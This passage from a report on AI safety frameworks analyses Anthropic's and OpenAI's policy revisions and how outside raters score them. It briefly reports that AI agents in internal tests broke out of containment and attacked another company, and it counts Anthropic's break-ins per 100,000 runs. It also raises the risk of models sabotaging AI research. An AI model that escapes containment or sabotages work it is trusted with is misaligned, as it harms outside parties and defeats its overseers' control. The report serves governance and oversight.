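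| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold; required disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risk acceptable. The largest change came in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by state-level hackers became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, as GovAI stressed, so the change weakened its promises about future models.

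In exchange, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress and try not to make a goal easier just because it cannot meet it. It also keeps an archive of old goals with their original wording, so readers can check whether it has changed them.

Anthropic's early record on the roadmap is good, although the goals varied in difficulty. By April 2026, it had met a goal to launch ambitious security research projects, which only required starting them. Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting a much harder goal, to develop an automated system for finding jailbreaks, but it finished almost three months early.

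Anthropic can also revise the replacements. Version 3.0 gave all staff with regular security clearance access to unredacted Risk Reports. Less than five months later, version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 employees, with a minimally redacted copy for the rest. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The change still leaves fewer people able to notice that a public report omits something important.

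Version 3.4 was still the policy in mid-November, when Zinner examined it in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). More changes may follow, because Anthropic plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### How the AI research threshold moved

A company can also loosen a framework by moving a threshold without changing the safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help. In 2024, the company turned this into a checkpoint for further testing because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first set required ASL-3 safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, and in 2025 it split that threshold in two.

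A model would reach the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 kept only a version of the higher threshold. Anthropic had just found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the lower one, which carried a duty to make an affirmative case about misalignment.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the remaining threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

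The July revision clarified that the rate of progress must be at least double both the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much of that help. Suppose the fastest earlier progress was 10 units a year, and that progress would now have slowed to 5 without AI. If AI systems keep it at 10, they have doubled the expected rate, but the threshold is not met because it requires 20.

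Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate of progress might stay steady. This makes sense for a threshold about speed. However, half of the progress in this example depends on AI systems, so they would have many chances to sabotage the work even though the pace had not risen. Anthropic has to rely on its separate misalignment threshold for that danger.

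Small changes of definition matter because the judgement about whether the models had crossed the threshold was close. The new wording took effect on 8 July, and the August Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models as they stood one week later. In that report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

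On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration. The consequences are unclear, however, because Version 3.4 requires outside review, and in some cases delay, for "highly capable" models, whereas Anthropic's finding was about the company's progress. The company said it was still working out the implications.

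### How the biological threshold moved

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One was for significant help to people with basic technical training, and the other was for substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. In version 3.0, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons and divided chemical and biological weapons into known and novel ones.

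Since May 2026, the threshold for novel weapons has depended on whether a model can replace scarce experts. A model reaches the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use it to develop and deploy a weapon capable of harm comparable to or worse than COVID-19. The weapon must also be one that, with only the AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

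This is much clearer than "substantial help". Mowshowitz also notes that the threshold definitions have become more detailed. But detail can make a threshold harder to reach, because a model has to meet every condition. A model that solved the hardest design problem but gave little help with producing or spreading the weapon might not reach the threshold, even if a capable team could handle those steps without the model.

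### Promises that depend on competitors

Some clauses let a company change its safeguards without revising the framework. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. GovAI notes that Anthropic broadened this exception in 2024 to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had used the exception, it would have pressed the US government to act.

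In April 2025, OpenAI adopted its own clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must stay more protective than that competitor, which limits the damage, but the least careful developer still influences how far OpenAI can lower its requirements.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could lower them if competitors were lax. It now begins with modest ones and promises to do more in certain situations:

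- If it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

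The first two promises leave a large gap, because neither applies if a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when competitive pressure is strongest. The second promise is also demanding because it requires strong evidence about every competitor. If there were three competitors and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have strong evidence about all three only 51% of the time.

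### Candour or retreat

Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, but it could not show from those tests that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and stronger models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

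Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes one original aim as a "forcing function", meaning that a company that had declared a model unsafe without certain protections would hurry to build them. Anthropic says this worked for ASL-3, which pushed it to develop better filters.

The same pressure can distort safety work if a developer can't put the required protections in place. Under the old policy, concluding that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, which gave it a reason not to reach that conclusion. Anthropic could also have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it said it had rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

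GovAI's reviewers disliked version 3.0 at first, particularly because dropping the pause commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. They later viewed it more favourably. As they saw it, Anthropic could keep the pause commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for lax competitors, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last because they thought honesty about constraints was better than promises nobody would keep. But Anthropic had other choices too. The reviewers themselves suggested minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval for releasing models above a certain level, neither of which would have required the company to do anything impossible.

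Their main worry was that some of the many companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might copy the weaker promises without the new reporting. There is no clear case of this yet. Most of the changes OpenAI has announced since then are stricter, though its rewritten framework will be better evidence than these announcements.

A critic commenting on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy would change as the company learned more, but never that it depended on what other companies did. The commenter called the change from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive". The exception for competitors had been in a footnote to the policy since the start, but GovAI agrees that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding.

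Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels, and critics largely agree about that timing but object to it. A commitment to restraint requires no sacrifice until it applies, so dropping it just beforehand removes most of its value, even if the reasons are good.

In November 2026, Anthropic declared in a filing that it had met its AI research threshold. This fits the argument that a company will be more candid when candour does not force it to stop. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and misleading investors has legal consequences, so securities law may explain the disclosure better than version 3.0 does. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

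Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Dropping the pause commitment evidently did not prevent a pause. But a pause on general release does not necessarily stop training or internal use, and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has relied mostly on the company's willingness to do so.

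### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The new version dropped the persuasion category and the recommended safety drills, and cut the four risk levels to two, High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, concedes that the lower levels no longer restricted anything, because every new model would reach at least Low and OpenAI could release a model rated Medium. But it argues that they helped people compare models on a finer scale. Without them, outsiders learn nothing about a model's progress from its official rating until the model reaches High.

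On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and the first signs that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework again, saying it needed a broader approach that covered training as well as release. When it announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical, it described the required safeguards but still linked to the April 2025 version. By early December, OpenAI appeared not to have published the new version.

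OpenAI therefore changed its practices before its framework. There is a good case for this order, because the company needed better monitoring within days and it makes sense to find out whether a 30-minute alert rule works before writing it into a permanent policy. In November, OpenAI also published an outline of its protections from research to release, so the public has some information about them.

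The drawback is that the new rules are scattered across announcements. OpenAI can change a practice described in a blog post without following the procedure for amending the framework, and readers cannot easily tell which statement takes priority. OpenAI presumably considers its new safeguards sufficient, since it has released a Critical model, but the framework still lacks the Critical standard it requires. If the rewrite leaves out the duty to halt, OpenAI will have dropped that duty after the first time it applied.

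### Telling adaptation from retreat

Some companies explain their changes less fully than Anthropic did in February. SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks found commitments that companies had weakened without stating a reason. xAI's softened promise to notify law enforcement is one of the clearest changes of this kind. Even for version 3.0, GovAI found no explanation for the removal of nuclear and radiological weapons, and could only guess that Anthropic thought them unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy covers.

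Outsiders can judge a revision by when it came, whether it tightened or loosened the rules, what new evidence the company cited, what replaced any safeguard it removed, and whether anyone outside the company approved it. Versions 3.0 and 3.2 of Anthropic's policy differ considerably on these points.

| Test | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Two weeks after Anthropic struggled to rule out the old AI research threshold | Made no release easier |
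| Direction | Looser on pausing and future security, stricter on reporting | Stricter: gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power over outside reviews |
| New evidence | Ambiguous biology tests, an inconclusive trial and the RAND report | None cited in the changelog |
| Replacement safeguard | Risk Reports and the roadmap | None needed, because nothing was removed |
| Outside approval | None | None |

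Version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's commitments, although Anthropic was unusually open about this. The evidence it cited showed that the old requirements were hard to apply and perhaps impossible to meet, but not that the models were less dangerous than Anthropic had thought. Anthropic can use Risk Reports, which are among the replacements, to tell the public that a model is dangerous, whereas the old commitment was supposed to keep such a model from being trained or released.

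Version 3.2 tightened the framework, even though Anthropic cited no new evidence for the change. A company should need much less evidence to add a safeguard than to remove one. The change has had little effect so far, because the Trust did not use its new power to request a review of the August Risk Report.

Timing is the easiest of these tests to misuse. A company learns most about a rule when it first has to apply it, so revisions that fix a real flaw will often come at the same time as revisions meant to avoid the rule. Anthropic, for example, discovered how ambiguous its thresholds were only when its models approached them. Suspicious timing is therefore a good reason to demand a fuller explanation, and perhaps an outside opinion before the change takes effect, but it does not prove bad faith.

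## How external ratings score robustness

Companies revise their frameworks so often that few people have time to compare them all. Outside groups therefore rate the frameworks, summarizing dozens of pages as a percentage or letter grade. Two of the most detailed ratings come from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

### SaferAI's percentages

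For *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, 50% that it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% that it meets the highest possible standard. A company that says it "may" do something scores lower than one that says it will. SaferAI's earlier ratings, from July 2025, also used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

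Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best existing provision for each criterion, about three times the median.

SaferAI gives no separate score for robustness, but 11 of its 65 criteria deal with it fairly directly. The table groups them into seven rows. Each of SaferAI's four dimensions counts for a quarter of the total, and the search for unknown risks counts for a fifth of one dimension. Its share of the total is therefore

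0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05

or 5%. The other shares follow in the same way.

| What the criteria cover | Share of total | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for unknown risks before release | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Finding new risks after release and acting on them | 1.25% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 63% | 63% |
| Allowing for improvements made after training | 0.75% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
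| How often the company repeats its tests | 1.25% | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Checking that safeguards still work | 5% | 43% | 43% | 23% | 20% | 43% |
| Halting when safeguards fall short | 3.25% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Escalation after an incident | 1.6% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 75% |

Anthropic earned the only perfect score in the table because its policy "specifies evaluation frequency in terms of both fixed time intervals and compute variation". Scores were lowest for the search for unknown risks, where the best was only 10%, so copying competitors would not help a company much. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA received a little credit for hinting that testing might reveal new dangers, but SaferAI found that no company describes "an explicit intent for discovering previously unidentified risk categories or vectors".

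Safety margins count for very little in the total score. To score well on the criterion for later improvements, a company has to explain how it allows for them, for example by stating the size of its margin and justifying it with forecasts. Full marks on this criterion would add less than one percentage point to the total. Another criterion, on whether safeguards match the dangers they are meant to control, also mentions margins but mostly covers other things.

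To score well on checking safeguards, a company has to explain how it would notice one weakening, and let outsiders review and repeat its tests. Google DeepMind lost marks in September 2025, when it replaced a promise to update its safety cases with a statement that it may do so. SaferAI also looked for numerical targets, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and no company scored above 10% for these. A company with no target can check a filter every week and never have to admit that the filter has failed.

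OpenAI got half marks on halting because it promises to stop development at the Critical level but does not say when it would withdraw a released model. NVIDIA scored highest on escalation because it commits to regular safety drills.

SaferAI has no dedicated criterion for whether safeguards fail independently, whether anyone has stress-tested the whole framework, or how the company revises it. These are three of the four indicators of robustness in the rubric by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung. Nobody appears to have published grades for real frameworks using that rubric, and SaferAI lists it as proposed but not applied. SaferAI expects frameworks that do well on its own criteria to do well on the rubric too. That is plausible for transparency or outside scrutiny, but less so for robustness, since a company could score highly with SaferAI even if all its safeguards shared one weakness.

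### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. For the summer edition, published in July, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, including current harms and governance. They used evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June. In early December, the institute listed no later edition on its website.

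Safety frameworks are one of the six domains. Reviewers receive evidence on four indicators: how a company identifies risks, analyses them and reduces them, and who is in charge. The evidence sheets include rows on unknown risks, the level of risk a company accepts and monitoring over time. Each reviewer decides how much each row should count and gives the whole domain one letter grade. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the domain grades.

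| Company | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | Not included |

OpenAI's drop may mean very little, because its average was 2.28 and a C+ begins at 2.3. The institute calls the grade a C+ at one point in its discussion of the results. Some of the other changes may also be unrelated to the companies' conduct, because the institute added two indicators on current harms and one reviewer.

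The reviewers' main complaint about frameworks was that companies had weakened their promises to pause. One thought Anthropic's retreat from its promise had undermined frameworks "across the board". Anthropic still got the highest framework grade because reviewers valued its detailed thresholds and provisions for outside review, but the letter grade doesn't show how much the retreat lowered its score.

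The grades at the bottom are also hard to interpret. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, partly for signing an industry commitment and having safety teams, although neither has its own framework. xAI, which has published a framework with some numerical thresholds, received a D.

Both ratings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second among the companies they both cover. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence. If SaferAI misread a framework, the mistake could affect both ratings.

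### One provision in two ratings

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI describes using red-teaming and bug bounties to find unknown vulnerabilities and emerging threats in its corporate, research and product systems. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers this passage under the heading "Identification of Unknown Risks". SaferAI gave OpenAI 0% for identifying unknown risks.

SaferAI's criterion suggests why, because it requires a pre-release process dedicated to finding unknown risks from the model itself. For a high score, the company must also describe the testers' time, access and expertise. OpenAI's passage is mainly about security. Finding a new way into OpenAI's network is useful, but it doesn't reveal a dangerous ability that is missing from OpenAI's list. SaferAI's reading therefore seems better.

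The institute's reviewers may have thought so too. They gave OpenAI's framework a C+, and outsiders cannot tell whether the passage raised the grade, lowered it or made no difference. If a reviewer treated everything equally, the row on unknown risks would be one of three rows under one of four indicators in one of six domains. Its share of the overall grade would be

1/3 × 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/72

or about 1.4%, compared with 5% in SaferAI's total.

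Credit can also depend on how a rater classifies a provision. Meta holds workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes. SaferAI counted these towards finding new risks after release, where Meta scored 63%, and gave Meta nothing for searching before release. The institute listed the workshops under risk modelling. If SaferAI had also given Meta 63% for searching before release, Meta's total would have risen by about three points, enough to tie with G42 for third place.

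### Written promises and actual practice

SaferAI scored only the frameworks because it wanted to compare formal, continuing commitments and thought that counting every publication would favour large companies. A company therefore gets no credit for good work it leaves out of its framework. For example, SaferAI did not count research on open-ended red-teaming that Anthropic published in 2022, because Anthropic's framework did not mention the practice and the company might since have stopped it.

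A company can also earn credit for a promise it doesn't keep. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share test results. The scores don't measure how well a company carries out its plans either. A company can score well for having a clear threshold even if that threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

SaferAI replies that it chose practices that companies should document publicly. On this view, a low score is a fair criticism of the framework even if the company does better in private. This is a good answer for readers who want to know whether outsiders can hold a company to its commitments, but a weaker one for readers who want to know how safe the company is.

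The Future of Life Institute also uses news reports, test results and a survey of the companies, which five of the nine answered in 2026. The institute cannot check what the companies say and has to assume that official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation.

Other groups test safeguards directly. In July 2026, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)). In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including under common methods of attack. A company can't improve its place in either ranking by rewriting its framework. But both measure whether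 known kinds of attack work, and neither rates a company's search for unlisted risks or its plans for responding when a safeguard fails.

Some trackers do not give scores. METR, for example, compares what companies have promised on subjects such as halting development. This avoids false precision but leaves readers to decide which differences matter.

Auditors with access to internal records could check whether a company follows its framework, for example whether a filter was switched on or a review took place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. How useful the audits are to the public will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine and publish.

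### How much depends on the weights

SaferAI chose its weights by judging how important each criterion was. Another rater could reasonably choose different weights, which would change the order of the companies. The next table uses only the seven rows on robustness from the earlier table. One column keeps SaferAI's relative weights, and the other counts every row equally.

| Company | SaferAI's weights | Equal weights |
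|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 22% |
| G42 | 22% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 14% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 11% |

With equal weights, OpenAI falls from second to fifth of the twelve companies, mostly because it sets no fixed interval between tests and that row now counts for more. Anthropic stays first under both weightings, so its lead on these criteria is fairly secure, but the order of the next four companies depends on the weights.

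Averaging also lets a company make up for a serious gap with strength elsewhere. Amazon scored 74% for its security measures, which it describes over nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards, but 0% for checking that its safeguards keep working. In an average, the first score partly offsets the second, even though good encryption doesn't reveal that a misuse filter has stopped working.

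### Disagreement between graders

Raters can give the same company very different scores. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute also ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, both overall and on frameworks. SaferAI says it considers only explicit commitments, and that Meta describes its threat scenarios and later monitoring in more detail than Google DeepMind does. Other raters also count research and model documentation.

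That explains much of the difference with AI Lab Watch, but less of the difference with the institute's framework grades, which have nearly the same scope as SaferAI's study. Timing may contribute to the latter difference, because the institute read framework versions that Meta and Google DeepMind published in April 2026, after SaferAI had finished scoring.

Graders also have to make difficult calls within a single study. SaferAI describes xAI's promise to shut down a dangerous system as heavily hedged, but it gave xAI 50% for its policy on halting, the same score as OpenAI, whose promise is firmer. SaferAI may have marked OpenAI down for not covering withdrawal after release, but the equal scores are hard to reconcile with its rule that firm promises should earn more.

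Neither rater publishes enough data to measure such disagreement. SaferAI's researchers discussed their scores until few differences remained, and published only the final ones. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that every reviewer chose a C or that some chose an A and others an F. Both raters could solve this with little effort by publishing the reviewers' first, independent scores without names.

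SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of its scores, so a company or critic can challenge any of them. It also discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, which came third. An outside check of G42's scores would be worthwhile, although its high rank does not show bias, since a company that takes a rater's advice may simply write a better framework.

### Standards from nuclear power and aviation

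SaferAI wants companies to state the risk they will accept as a probability multiplied by a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. All twelve companies scored 0% on the strictest version of this requirement. Nuclear engineers can estimate such figures partly from long records of pump and valve failures. AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophes, so a company could earn points by publishing a number it cannot support.

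SaferAI accepts that its standard is aspirational, but replies that investors, regulators and the public may expect AI companies to offer the same assurance as other dangerous industries. It also suggests that low scores have two causes. In governance, a framework combining the companies' best provisions would score 75%, while the median is 20%, so good practices exist but most companies have not adopted them. In risk analysis, the best provisions combined would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods.

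Seven of the twelve companies got 0% for internal audit, which they could fix now by adopting audit practices from banks or airlines. A 0% for lacking a numerical risk limit is less clearly the company's fault, but a company that can't put a number on its limit could still describe in words the outcomes it will not accept, as Meta does.

### Ratings of texts that have changed

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic's perfect score for test frequency was based on a fixed interval and a limit on growth between tests, neither of which is in version 3.4. If Anthropic got 0% for test frequency today, its total would fall by only 1.25 points, which a reader comparing totals would hardly notice. The drop would be smaller if SaferAI gave some credit for the regular Risk Reports.

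Some of the institute's evidence was also out of date. Its sheets use version 3.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, which Anthropic had replaced in May. They also cover Anthropic's separate compliance framework but omit OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published before the evidence cutoff. Reviewers therefore judged Anthropic on two documents and OpenAI only on its Preparedness Framework.

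The institute publishes its index twice a year, and it reports that SaferAI last updated its online ratings in July 2026. SaferAI argues that keeping its method fixed lets readers see when a company weakens its commitments. This works well if the rater stores every version and scores each change. A total score across 65 criteria is less useful for this, because a company can drop one important promise, add several minor ones and end up with the same total.

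### OpenAI's scores and the July incident

OpenAI was near the top of both ratings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Some of its best marks were for things that did not prevent the attack. SaferAI gave it 90% each for its methods of eliciting a model's full ability, its Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee. Strong elicitation made the July tests more dangerous, and the on-call staff who let the tests continue in June belonged to neither the advisory group nor the board committee. None of SaferAI's 65 criteria is specifically about containing a model while the company tests it.

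Other scores fit later events better. OpenAI got 25% for escalation and 0% for searching for unknown risks. But it scored 25% or less on 42 of the 65 criteria, so almost any failure would have matched a low score. Such a match is poor evidence that the rating can predict where a company will fail.

The Future of Life Institute reviewers' written advice came closer to identifying the risk of internal use than their grades did. They ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, mainly because it tested for many risks and worked with varied outside testers. But OpenAI had indicated that some outside testing ended only after a period of wide internal use, and the reviewers advised it to assess the risks before that use began. Within two months, agents in an internal test had attacked another company. The reviewers could not have known how soon this might happen, because OpenAI had not yet disclosed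 the warning signs its staff saw in May.

One incident does not show that the ratings are worthless. Anthropic, which came first in both, had break-ins of its own, but outsiders know of them because it searched its records and published the results. A company that never searches will report no such incidents. Leading developers also run more of the dangerous tests in which these failures occur, so counting incidents could make the highest-rated companies look the least safe.

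A fair test of whether higher-scoring companies have fewer safeguard failures would compare their failure rates for a given amount of testing or use. Every company would need to have the same duty to look for failures and report them. Anthropic's review provides one failure rate, about four break-ins per 100,000 runs that could have reached the internet. No comparable figures exist for the other rated companies, and even if they did, a dozen companies would be a small sample.
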